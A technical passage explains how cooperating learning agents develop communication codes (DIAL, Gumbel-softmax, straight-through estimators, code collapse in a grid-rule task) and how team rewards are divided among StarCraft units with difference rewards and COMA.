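where Q_L is the listener's estimate for the action it took. The second factor is how much that estimate would have changed with a slightly different message. The third is m̂(1 − m̂), the slope of the logistic function, and the last is how the speaker's weights affect x. When one message influences the next, as in the riddle, the calculation continues through the chain, so that an error on day 6 can correct a message from day 2.

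Foerster and colleagues use a small game to show why this helps. The speaker sees a digit, 0 or 1, and sends a message. The listener sees a digit of its own and picks 0 or 1. The team earns +1 if the two digits and the listener's pick add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the listener still picks at random and its estimates are near zero, but they happen to depend slightly on the message. For example, a higher message might raise the estimate a little when the listener's digit and pick add up to an even number, and lower it when they don't. If the speaker's digit is 0, there are four cases:

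| Listener's digit | Listener's pick | Reward | Slope of the listener's estimate | Push on the message (reward × slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The rewards average zero whatever the speaker sends, so a RIAL speaker learns nothing from them. A DIAL speaker gets the same push toward a higher message in every case, including the losses. If its digit is 1, every reward and every push changes sign, so the speaker learns to send low numbers. The listener must react to the message at least slightly, because otherwise the slope is zero and DIAL can't start either.

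The noise in step 2 prepares the agents for sending single bits. A real number can carry much more than one bit, and agents could learn to rely on fine differences that disappear when the message becomes 0 or 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 blurs nearby values until only about two are distinguishable, and speakers learn to send numbers far from the middle. When Foerster and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.5 in a game where agents had one bit to describe ten digits, the agents kept only about 70% of their training score once their messages became bits. With four bits they lost nothing, because four bits are enough to identify ten digits.

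### What the two methods achieved in 2016

With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal plan within 5,000 games, and DIAL was fastest when all agents used copies of one network. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network again did best, while RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents who couldn't communicate. Zaiem and Bennequin compare DIAL with the group's earlier method, which shared one network but passed no gradient between agents. Both usually reached 100% of the best possible score with three prisoners and 90% with four, but DIAL needed about 1,000 games and the earlier method about 20,000. With four prisoners, some runs of the earlier method still had not learned after 500,000 games. Part of the missing 10% may be unavoidable, since a single light can't show whether one, two or three prisoners have already visited.

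Foerster and colleagues also tested two games with images of handwritten digits. In the first, each agent sees a red or green digit, sends one bit, and then chooses between two actions. Sending whether the digit is odd or even earns each agent 2 points on average, while sending its color earns 1. DIAL did much better than RIAL, which moved between mediocre codes. In the second game, the agents exchange one bit at a time and receive a reward only at the end, for guessing each other's digit. Four bits reach the partner before the guess, enough for sixteen messages. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the ten digits and reached the best possible score, whereas RIAL agents failed to learn.

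### Passing a gradient through discrete symbols

DIAL listeners train on numbers between 0 and 1 but receive bits afterwards. With longer messages, this mismatch can lower the success rate. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), agents' success rate fell by up to 20% when they trained on continuous messages and then switched to discrete symbols.

One could have the listener read discrete symbols during training too, but then the gradient stops. A tiny change in the speaker's weights usually leaves its choice of symbol unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The Gumbel-softmax method, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. Suppose the speaker assigns probability pₖ to symbol k. Adding a certain kind of random noise, gₖ, to each log pₖ and picking the largest sum selects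 each symbol with exactly the right probability. The method replaces "pick the largest" with a weighted mix of all the symbols:

wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the mix comes to a single symbol. If three symbols have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, the second symbol has the largest sum of log probability and noise. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0.

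Havrylov and Titov avoided the mismatch with a straight-through estimator. The listener reads the single chosen symbol, but the backward calculation uses the slope of the smooth mix, as if the listener had read the mix. An older, simpler version omits the noise and uses the slope of the speaker's probabilities.

This gradient is biased, meaning that it can be wrong even on average. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, show the problem with a single bit b and a loss of (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for b = 0 and 0.3025 for b = 1, so the best choice is always 0. But the slope at 0 is −0.9, which suggests that a larger b would be better. That is true of a small step, but the only larger value available is 1. The slope at 1 is +1.1. If the speaker sends 1 with probability p, the simpler straight-through version gives an average slope of

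−0.9(1 − p) + 1.1p = 2p − 0.9

This is zero at p = 0.45, so the speaker stops learning there while still sending the worse bit in 45% of rounds. In Tucker and colleagues' experiment, training on the smooth mix also ended in a random blend of both bits, while the unbiased methods found the right answer.

Lowering the temperature solved this toy problem, but it makes the gradient noisier and may not remove the bias of the straight-through version. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves that under certain conditions part of the bias remains however low the temperature, because the listener reads a symbol while the slope belongs to a mix. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, discuss ReinMax, a correction that averages the slopes at the two values. In the example, that gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, exactly the true difference in loss. But ReinMax also adds noise. In one of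 their tests, its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator.

A biased gradient often works well in practice. In Havrylov and Titov's game, the speaker used up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 to describe a photograph so that the listener could pick it out from 127 others. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as the straight-through method and led to worse codes, except when messages had only one symbol. After 400 updates, the biased gradient was less than 90 degrees from the true one more than 99% of the time, so small steps along it almost always helped.

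Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compared five ways of sending bits under the same conditions. In the table, x is the speaker's output and n is random noise:

| Method | What the listener reads in training | Slope used for the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL's original unit | logistic(x + n) | that of logistic(x + n) |
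| Straight-through | 1 if x is positive, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Gumbel-softmax | a mix of 0 and 1 | that of the mix |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | a sampled 0 or 1 | that of the mix |
| Straight-through version of DIAL's unit | 1 if x + n is positive, otherwise 0 | that of logistic(x + n) |

In one game, five agents each received a number from 0 to 255 and had to decide whether all the numbers were the same. The plain straight-through method came close to the maximum score after 5,000 training iterations, while the others took more than 60,000 to reach their best scores. But when the researchers introduced random bit errors into a simpler version of the game, the plain straight-through agents failed and sent the same message for both possible numbers. Agents trained with the noisy methods learned codes that mostly survived the errors. Vanneste and colleagues suspect that the noise in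 these methods makes speakers try more codes. The researchers' own method, the last in the table, was the only one that never failed.

### What the listener's side has to allow

All of these methods require a differentiable listener, meaning one whose answer changes smoothly with the message, so that one can compute a slope. They also require the listener's weights, or someone who will run the backward calculation on them. The original set-up also trains speaker and listener together, which Foerster and colleagues call centralized learning, but the agents can act separately after training.

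A human listener can explain what went wrong but can't supply a gradient. The provider of a closed language model typically returns text without giving access to the weights. It could in principle compute the gradient and send it back, but it would have to run a backward pass for every training message. A separate organization that trains its own agents would have to do the same for a competitor or partner, and if it then updated its agents, the speaker's training would be out of date. In all these cases, the speaker has only the outcome and whatever the partner chooses to reveal.

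Even when one team owns both models, sending messages as text keeps the listener's error from reaching the speaker directly. In *Language Model Networks*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) point out that messages in ordinary language work with any model one can call over the internet, but turning them into words cuts the gradient. They instead connect copies of a small language model through lists of numbers and use the error in the final answer to train first the connections and then the models too, so the speakers learn from the listeners' mistakes.

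### Language models that send their internal states

Several recent systems pass on a key-value cache, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes as the numbers that a language model's attention layers compute for each token it reads and reuse as it writes. In *Draft-KV*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had one model draft an answer and sent a second model the part of the cache formed during drafting. They kept both models frozen and used the listener's error to train only a small link, with about a million adjustable numbers, that translates the speaker's cache into a form the listener can use.

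The best test of such a system is to give the listener a message that the speaker wrote for a different question. With an 8-billion-parameter speaker and a half-billion-parameter listener, accuracy on a general knowledge test was 78.0% with the right message, 36.4% with a message for another question and 37.5% with no message. Sending the same draft as text gave 72.1%. The speaker alone scored 75.0%, so the listener's gain came mainly from the stronger model's knowledge.

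In a second test, closer to a signaling game, each model saw only part of the evidence needed to answer. On one set of such questions, the same pair scored 42.5%, compared with 35.2% for the speaker alone and 32.3% for the listener alone. The benefit depends on a good speaker. With a 0.6-billion-parameter speaker, the pair scored 21.9%, well below what the listener scored alone.

The researchers also swapped messages in earlier systems. In one, Cache-to-Cache, communication appeared to raise a listener's accuracy on science questions by 15.4 points, but replacing every message with one for an unrelated question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The link had been trained on the listener's error, and a gradient through the channel reduces that error whether or not the improvement depends on the message, so the link learned to improve the listener's answers whatever the message contained.

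The same doubt applies to *Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which language models take turns adding to a shared cache before the last one answers. Training raised one model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 39.9% when it worked alone to 60.1%. The paper describes gradients that flow back through every agent, but its diagram of the method shows updates only to the last one. If the diagram is right, only the listener learned from the training.

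## Passing on a rule by reward alone, and the collapse into one message

In the image games, the speaker had to convey which picture was the target, but in Capone's experiment it has to convey a rule, which the listener applies to a case the speaker never sees. Capone modeled the experiment on a study of two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who worked out hidden rules from examples and passed them on by gesture or drawing. Capone trained the same networks both from reward alone and with the listener's error gradient, and comparing the two shows what a speaker loses when it learns only how well the team did.

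### Eight symbols for a rule

The rules transform small colored grids. There are thirty basic operations, such as rotating the grid, sliding all the colored cells to one side, swapping two colors or adding a border. A rule applies one, two or three of them in order. In each round, the speaker sees two to four example grids before and after the rule, and writes eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. The listener sees only these symbols and a new grid, and has to produce the transformed grid. The speaker has far more messages than it needs for the roughly 1,800 rules in the experiment.

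Capone compared three channels. In the reward channel, the speaker learns by REINFORCE. It writes four messages for the same examples, the listener tries each one, and the speaker becomes more likely to send those that scored above the group's average and less likely to send the rest. The score is the share of cells that the listener gets right, so the speaker gets more information than it would from a win or a loss. In the gradient channel, the listener's error passes back to the speaker through the straight-through Gumbel-softmax method. In the continuous channel, eight lists of 128 numbers replace the symbols, which shows roughly how well the pair could do with an almost unrestricted message. In all three channels, the listener learns from the correct output grid.

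The speaker must also learn to recognize the rule in the examples, and it learned this poorly from reward. When the speaker's visual network had to learn through the channel, pairs solved 1.7% of new three-step rules under reward and 7.7% with the gradient. Capone then trained the visual network separately, by teaching it that two halves of a set of examples follow the same rule, and froze it. The network never saw a label for the rule or the answer to the test grid, but its output identified the rule in 93% of unseen cases. The results below come from pairs with this frozen network, so the speaker had to learn from reward only how to name rules it could already tell apart.

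### Rules that training never showed

To test whether the code works for new rules, Capone kept some combinations of operations out of training. This was not enough, because different sequences of operations can do the same thing. Rotating a grid and then recoloring it gives the same result as recoloring it and then rotating it, so agents that trained on one order have in effect trained on the other. Training also rotated, mirrored and recolored whole rounds at random, which produced more duplicates of this kind. When Capone checked every held-out rule against the training rules, only 6 of the 212 held-out pairs of operations did anything new, compared with 100 of the 300 held-out triples. The main test uses those 100 triples, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right.

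When training went from simple rules to complex ones, pairs of agents solved 15.8% of new triples of operations under reward, 19.1% with the gradient and 19.2% with the continuous channel. Since even the continuous channel left about four out of five unsolved, most failures probably came from carrying out three steps in a row and not from the symbols. The listener did rely on the messages, since the share of correct cells on held-out pairs of operations fell from 0.81 to 0.36 under reward and from 0.87 to 0.35 with the gradient when it received a message from a different round.

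### All the rules at once

The speaker that learned from reward was sensitive to the order of training. The 15.8% came from staged training that began with single operations, then added pairs, then triples. When all the rules were mixed together from the first step, which Capone calls joint training, the reward channel solved 2.3% of new triples. With pairs first and single operations second, it solved 3.2%. The gradient channel solved between 18.4% and 19.3% in all three orders.

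Joint training did no better when Capone gave each symbol its own credit, based on how much it had improved the listener's internal state. Credit assignment had seemed the likely problem, because one score has to reinforce or weaken eight symbols together. Giving the pair more rounds with single operations did not help, and neither did sampling more messages per round.

After joint training, the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. This is collapse, the extreme form of the pooling that Barrett's urn learners got stuck in. The collapsed speakers still used six or seven different messages for the thirty basic operations, but that is far too few for a listener to know which rule to apply.

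### Why a collapsed code stays collapsed

Suppose that the listener ignores the message. The REINFORCE gradient, ∇J = Σₘ ∇π(m | x) · w(m, x), weights each change in the speaker's message probabilities π by the average reward w that follows. This reward is now the same for every message, so it can move outside the sum:

∇J = w(x) · Σₘ ∇π(m | x) = w(x) · ∇1 = 0

On average, then, the speaker can't increase its reward by changing its messages. In Capone's version, all four messages in a group earn the same reward, so none scores above the average.

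Now suppose instead that the speaker's messages don't depend on the target. If it sends message m with the same probability s(m) for every target, Bayes' rule gives the listener

P(t | m) = P(t) · s(m) / Σₜ′ P(t′) · s(m) = P(t)

When the speaker always sends the same message, the listener learns nothing from it and does just as well to ignore it. Each agent's behavior is then a best reply to the other's, so the pair can stay there even though a working code would earn both of them more. Game theorists call this babbling. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a pair with an unused channel has converged, but to the wrong equilibrium. The agents therefore need something that steers them toward a better equilibrium, which a stronger learning algorithm or a larger channel will not do.

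Near this point, learning is also very slow. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, work out the case of two equally likely targets. In the two-box game, let x be how much more often the speaker shows card A for the left box than for the right one, and let y be how much more often the listener opens the left box on card A than on card B. Their result amounts to a win rate of

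W = 1/2 + xy/2

The speaker's gain from changing x is proportional to y, and the listener's gain from changing y is proportional to x. If y is 0.02, the better card for a box wins only two percentage points more often than the worse one. The speaker would have to try each card about 5,000 times before that difference reached two standard errors, and the listener's habits would have changed by then. Lőrincz and colleagues add that if sending or reading a message carries a penalty, the agents may learn to stop communicating before they have found a code. In their simulations, agents that did not model each other's rewards failed more often as the penalty grew.

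But slow learning alone does not trap a pair. When x and y are both slightly positive, each makes the other grow, which is why urn learners in the two-box game always escape. So something besides slow learning must keep other pairs stuck.

### When a weak hint changes nothing

One reason is that the listener may have an action that is clearly best without any message. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) argue in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the uninformative equilibrium can then be stable, because the listener should disregard messages that carry only a little information.

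For example, suppose that box 1 holds the prize 80% of the time and box 2 holds it 20% of the time. The speaker has begun to use its cards slightly differently, showing card B in 50% of rounds for box 1 and 55% for box 2. On seeing card B, the listener should believe that the prize is in box 2 with probability

0.2 × 0.55 / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.22

That is a little more than 20%, but the best choice is still box 1. The listener therefore does best to ignore the information in the card, and the speaker gets no reward for its small step in the right direction. The listener should switch to box 2 only if card B is more than four times as likely for box 2 as for box 1. Eccles and colleagues add that an entropy bonus makes the problem worse because it pushes the speaker back toward random messages.

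An uninformative code is no longer a trap if the listener can adjust its answer by small amounts. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a speaker that learns from reward and a listener that always knows the speaker's current rule and gives the best reply to it. The target is one of 21 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The listener names a number, and both agents lose the square of its distance from the target. Without information, the listener's best reply is 0.5. If some message comes slightly more often from high targets, the best reply to it rises slightly above 0.5. That makes the message work a little better for high targets, so the speaker sends it for them more often, and the uninformative code breaks down.

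In their simulations, pairs that started from uninformative messages always ended with at least 98% of the possible gain from communicating. None reached 100%, because the speaker still sometimes sent random messages and the listener allowed for this by answering more cautiously. Collapse is therefore not inevitable when a speaker learns from reward, but this listener did not have to learn, as it usually would.

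Capone's listener has to learn, and it picks a color for each cell, so a weak hint in the message may not change its answer or the speaker's reward. Capone also kept some randomness in the speaker's choices, so even a collapsed speaker kept trying other symbols, but this doesn't help if the listener has already learned to ignore them.

The gradient channel can avoid the trap because, as with DIAL, the speaker learns something if the listener's network reacts even slightly to the message, whether or not any answer changes. According to Capone, staged training instead keeps the pair from entering the trap. In the first stage the rules are a few dozen equally likely single operations, and a speaker that sends the same message for all of them does measurably worse than one that tells them apart. By the time training moves to longer rules, the listener already uses the messages.

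*Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) suggests a third solution, mixing in already informative signals from an outside source. The listener can't tell which signals come from the speaker, so it has a reason to attend to all of them, and the speaker can then earn rewards by imitating the useful ones. In simulations of agents collecting resources, the outside signals had a positive effect and speakers learned to imitate them. If the outside signals are too frequent, the listener rarely receives the speaker's own messages and the speaker gets little practice.

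Cope and McBurney also show how wide the gap can be if the speaker has something else to do. Suppose there are four equally likely targets, a right guess earns the team 1 point, and the speaker can earn a sure 0.5 points by working instead of sending a signal. A team that never communicates then averages 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 points. A method that keeps the better of two teams will choose a communicating team over this one only if that team's listener guesses right more than 75% of the time after a signal. It would therefore reject a code that raises the listener's accuracy from 25% to 50%.

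### Speaking without being heard

A collapsed pair lacks both positive signaling and positive listening, terms that Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message makes it behave differently than it would without one. Either property can be present without the other.

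Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to send informative messages even when those messages barely affect the listener. Two agents with partly conflicting interests exchanged messages and then each chose an action, with new random payoffs every round. After training, an agent's message helped to predict its own next action, but changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent in 89% of games with two actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. The link between an agent's message and its action was just as strong when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training. The link arose because the same internal layers of the network produced both the action and the message. With separate networks, it almost disappeared.

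Capone's test with messages from the wrong round avoids this mistake, because it measures listening and not just signaling.

### A reward for messages that depend on the input

If collapse is what holds back joint training, an incentive for positive signaling should repair it without any staging. Capone added a term to the speaker's loss for each of the eight positions in the message:

−0.1 · [H(p̄) − mean H(p)]

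Here p is the speaker's set of probabilities for the 32 symbols in one round, p̄ is the average of p over all the rounds in a batch, and H is the entropy. The first part is large if the speaker uses many symbols across the batch, and the second part is small if it is definite about which symbol to use in each round. The difference is an estimate of the mutual information between the symbol and what the speaker saw. With two symbols and two equally common rules, it comes out as follows, with entropy in natural units:

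| Speaker's habit | H(p̄) | Mean H(p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks A or B at random, whatever the rule | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Sends A 90% of the time for rule 1 and B 90% of the time for rule 2 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Always sends A for rule 1 and B for rule 2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

An ordinary entropy bonus would be largest in the second row, where the messages are useless. The information term is zero for either kind of uninformative speaker. The speaker can also compute it from its own probabilities, without information from the listener, so it suits agents that learn only from outcomes.

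With this term, jointly trained agents solved 15.0% of new triples, compared with 2.3% without it. The difference from staged training was 0.8 points, which was too small to detect (95% confidence interval from 3.0 points worse to 1.2 points better).

The idea comes from Eccles and colleagues, who could not get it to work in this simple form. They found that maximizing mutual information directly led to poor solutions, and suspected the shape of the problem. The best speakers under that measure never vary their message for a given input, and at that extreme the slope of the entropy is infinite. Speakers also can't move gradually from one such code to another without becoming less definite on the way. They therefore used

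−λ · H(p̄) + mean (H(p) − H*)²

which asks the speaker to keep its entropy in each round near a target H*, usually about half the maximum. The λ sets the weight of the first part. Capone's lower limit on the speaker's entropy may do the same job of keeping it away from the extreme.

Eccles and colleagues built a second term for the listener, which rewards it for acting differently with the message than without it. They tested both in a game where each agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and the listener must give the sum of the two. A listener that ignores the message can guess the speaker's digit and win 10% of the time, and pairs without either term never got beyond that. In a second game, one agent could see a treasure that only the other could reach. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents learned to use the channel:

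| Added term | Sum of two digits | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| For the speaker | 98% | 84% |
| For the listener | 88% | 64% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit game, either term could start the process, because a speaker that varied its messages gave the listener something to learn from, and a listener that reacted to messages did the same for the speaker. An earlier idea, rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, worked in none of the 50 runs. Eccles and colleagues explain that the most influential message may have nothing to do with what the speaker sees. Garrido-Merchán adds that no message influences a listener that ignores them all, so the speaker still has no reason to prefer one over another.

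The information term has a similar weakness, because it rewards any message that depends on the input, whether or not the content is relevant. A speaker could earn this reward by reporting the size of the example grids. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge this, and they intended the terms only to get agents to start using the channel, after which the ordinary reward should take over. In the treasure hunt, agents that did start using it often reported on only one of the four tunnels. Capone's speaker had an advantage because its frozen visual network had already learned to pick out the rule, which left less irrelevant detail to report.

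### Information and variety

A speaker can also use more messages without conveying much more about the rule. Capone tried rewarding the speaker only for cells that the rule changes, so that the listener could no longer earn points by leaving most of the grid unchanged. This roughly doubled the number of messages for the thirty basic operations, to between 13 and 16, but half of the operations still shared one message and the pair solved even fewer new triples. Capone therefore measured how often one could identify the rule from the message alone, on rounds not used to match messages to rules. Chance is 1% for the 100 new triples.

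| Training | Messages that identify the triple | New triples solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, joint | 8–10% | 2.3% |
| Reward paid only for changed cells | 10–11% | 1.9% |
| Reward, staged | 24–35% | 15.8% |
| Gradient | 47–56% | 18.4–19.3% |

Across 50 runs with the reward channel, success on new triples rose with this measure (rank correlation 0.92). The correlation alone can't show that missing information caused the failures, because a listener that trained alongside a bad speaker may also have learned badly. To separate the two causes, Capone trained a fresh listener on a frozen speaker, as Rita and colleagues had done. The new listeners solved 11 to 12% of new triples when the speakers had staged training or the information term, and at most 3% when the speakers had failing codes. So the failures came mostly from the messages, for this kind of listener and this amount of training.

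In six other runs, Capone instead kept the speaker's choices random for longer. The speaker's most probable messages ended up as informative as those of a staged speaker, but the listeners had trained on noisy samples of these messages and solved only 6.5 to 9.1% of new triples. An informative code is therefore not enough if the speaker doesn't use it consistently.

### A few labels or a graded map

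The speaker succeeded about as often when trained by reward as by gradient, but the codes were quite different. Under reward, it gave most operations a consistent label, which many rules shared. In one run, one symbol marked nearly every operation that changes colors or adds a border, another marked the geometric ones, and a second position distinguished operations within a group. The speaker used its most frequent message for an operation in 87% of rounds. Under the gradient, it used a wider range of symbols and sent its most frequent message in only 56% of rounds.

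To see how this scales, Capone asked both kinds of pair to name rules from ARC-1, a collection of grid puzzles for testing abstract reasoning. Each puzzle became a family of similar problems. Capone then used two methods to identify the family from the message. Exact lookup works only if the speaker has sent the same message before. The nearest-message method picks the family whose earlier message differs from the new one in the fewest positions.

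| With 239 rule families | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Families identified by exact lookup | 9% | 22% |
| Families identified by nearest message | 9% | 42% |
| Share of a family's rounds with its most frequent message | 76% | 25% |

Chance is 0.4%. The gradient-trained speaker rarely sends the same message twice for a family, but its messages for each family resemble one another, so the nearest earlier message often identifies the right family. The reward-trained speaker in effect reuses about 50 messages. If each message could stand for only one family, even a perfect decoder would be right only about 21% of the time. The speaker falls well short of that because it doesn't always send the same message for a given family.

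The difference probably arises because the gradient pushes the speaker in similar directions for similar rules. When a speaker learns only which complete messages did better, little in its training leads it to give similar rules similar messages.

Longer messages and a larger alphabet did not help the reward-trained speaker. Doubling the message to 16 symbols raised the number of distinct messages to as many as 63, but they still identified only 9 to 10% of families. Quadrupling the alphabet lowered that share to between 4% and 8%. With the information term at its usual weight, the share stayed at 9 to 10%, and it reached 14% in one run with three times the weight. Having too few distinct messages for the number of rules is therefore a separate problem from collapse, and the information term, which fixes collapse, barely reduces it.

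The usual sample estimate of mutual information would give a perfect score to a speaker that sends random messages, because a message that occurs only once always seems to belong to a single family. Testing the decoder on rounds it has not seen avoids this error, and random messages then score at chance.

Neither code has words for the operations. A message for a two-step rule contained the speaker's message for one of its steps in only 4% of cases when the pairs trained on reward and 2% when they trained with the gradient, compared with about 1% by chance. The pairs handle new combinations in some other way that Capone could not identify. They are also far from solving real puzzles. They solved three of eighty unseen ARC-1 families at an easy setting and none at the original difficulty.

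### Where collapse happens

Capone found a similar pattern in people by reanalyzing a 2008 experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith, in which each participant learned an invented language for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. After ten generations, the languages had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five. When the researchers removed words with more than one meaning before passing the language on, it kept about 16 words. The cause was different, because the participants were learning and recalling words rather than trying to win a game with a partner, but in both cases the code lost most of its messages when nothing kept them distinct.

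A pilot with language models gave mixed support for the remedies. Capone had two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, play the game using 32 symbols with no meaning in English. Under reward alone, the code collapsed in all four runs with joint training and all four with staged training, even though staged training had worked for the small networks. With the information term, seven of eight trained pairs had an informative code, and they solved 6 to 8% of new triples, compared with 1.3% for a control. The pilot was small and used a slightly different reward, so the failure of staging may have causes other than the type of model.

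Not every set of rules leads to collapse, either. Capone repeated the comparison with four subsets of the original thirty operations. Under joint training, the code collapsed on three of them but not on the fourth, a random selection of seventeen operations. It never collapsed on a new set of seventeen operations, such as counting and sorting, where joint training scored within a point of staged training and the continuous channel.

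Capone tried to predict which sets were at risk of collapse from the number of operations, how easily the speaker could confuse them, how much credit one operation earns when the answer calls for another, and how much the message is worth to the listener. None of these worked. The last failure is the most surprising, because the explanation for staged training assumes that a pair avoids collapse when a useful message earns it noticeably more reward. For now, a designer has to train the agents and count their messages to find out whether a task is at risk. Adding the information term from the start is easier, and Capone found that it does no harm where no collapse would have occurred.

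## Team rewards in StarCraft and how they are divided among agents

The speakers in the earlier games shared their reward with one partner. In a battle in the video game StarCraft, a unit may share it with four or nine others, any of which may have decided the result. Researchers who train agents on these battles have developed several ways to divide a team's reward among its members. Some of these methods fail on the speaker's problem because of how a speaker and a listener depend on each other.

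A StarCraft player normally runs an economy as well as an army, but researchers use only the fighting. This part of the game, called micromanagement, consists of deciding where each unit stands and which enemy it shoots. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard set of such battles, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The agents send no messages, and each sees only its own unit's surroundings.

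The partial view makes the battles much harder. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) used an earlier version of StarCraft and limited each unit's view to its firing range, so a unit couldn't tell whether an enemy that had disappeared was dead or only out of range. In battles between teams of five marines, a simple script that made all units run forward and shoot one enemy at a time won 98% with a full view and 66% with the partial one. Part of the drop probably came from the loss of a command that walks a unit into range before it fires.

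In that study, every unit received the same reward at each step. It was the damage the team dealt minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health. In *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) removed the intermediate rewards from nine battles in SMACv2, a later version of the challenge, and gave agents only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end.

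This final reward carries very little information for any one unit. Suppose a win requires five units to each make the right choice, and each does so 20% of the time. One unit's right choice then raises the chance of winning from zero to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

### Training together and acting alone

Agents usually learn these battles in a simulator, which gives researchers access to the full state of the battle and every unit's action. In centralized training with decentralized execution, an additional network can use this information during training. After training, researchers discard that network, and each unit acts on its own view.

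A single network could also control all the units during training. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tried this on two-player maze tasks, and often only one agent did any work. They call the other a lazy agent. Their example is a football team of two that learns from the number of goals it scores. If one player scores with 30% of its shots and the other with 10%, the team is less likely to score when the weaker player shoots. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

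Agents that each learn on their own from the team reward can mistake a teammate's success for the result of their own actions. Maisonhaute and colleagues' agent did this when it learned to walk away from resources.

### Difference rewards

One remedy is to ask how the team would have done without an agent's action. The difference reward for agent *i* is

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

where r is the team's reward, s the state, u the actions of all agents, u₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except *i*, and cᵢ a default action, such as standing still.

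Suppose two marines each deal 6 damage to an enemy while a third steps out of range, and the reward is the damage dealt. Under a shared reward, all three receive 12. If either shooter had stood still, the team would have received 6, so each shooter's difference reward is 6. The third marine's is 0. Now suppose the 12 damage kills the enemy and the kill adds 10 to the reward. The team receives 22, but it would have received 6 if either shooter had stood still, so each shooter's difference reward is 16. The difference rewards add up to more than the team's reward because the kill required both shooters.

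An action that raises an agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did. Computing that term for ten units takes ten additional simulations per step, and a default action that makes sense in every situation can be hard to find. Foerster and colleagues add that in StarCraft, as in the real world, researchers can't return to an exact earlier moment and replay it.

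### COMA: a counterfactual from a learned critic

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), replaces the simulations with estimates. During training, a critic that sees the whole battle learns Q(s, u), the reward it expects after the units take the actions u. The credit for agent *i* is

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σₐ πᵢ(a) · Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

The sum is a baseline that averages the critic's estimates over the agent's possible actions, weighted by the agent's own probabilities πᵢ. It keeps the teammates' actions the same and doesn't require a default action.

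| Action of one marine | Probability | Critic's estimate | Credit if the marine takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 10 | +2.8 |
| Retreat | 0.3 | 4 | −3.2 |
| Stand still | 0.2 | 5 | −2.2 |

The baseline here is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2. Like the baseline in REINFORCE, it reduces noise without changing the average learning step. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), it also removes the part of the estimate that teammates account for.

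COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as input and has one output for each of the agent's own actions. For five units with ten actions each, that is ten outputs. A critic with one output for every combination of actions would need 100,000, which would be impractical.

The 2017 results are now history, but they separate the effect of the shared critic from that of the counterfactual baseline. The table shows average win rates over 35 training runs, with the better of two variants in the first two columns:

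| Battle (equal teams) | Separate critics | Shared critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27% | 39% | 47% |

In three of the four battles, the shared critic improved results more than the counterfactual did. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the critic, and the model describes each agent's credit in words.
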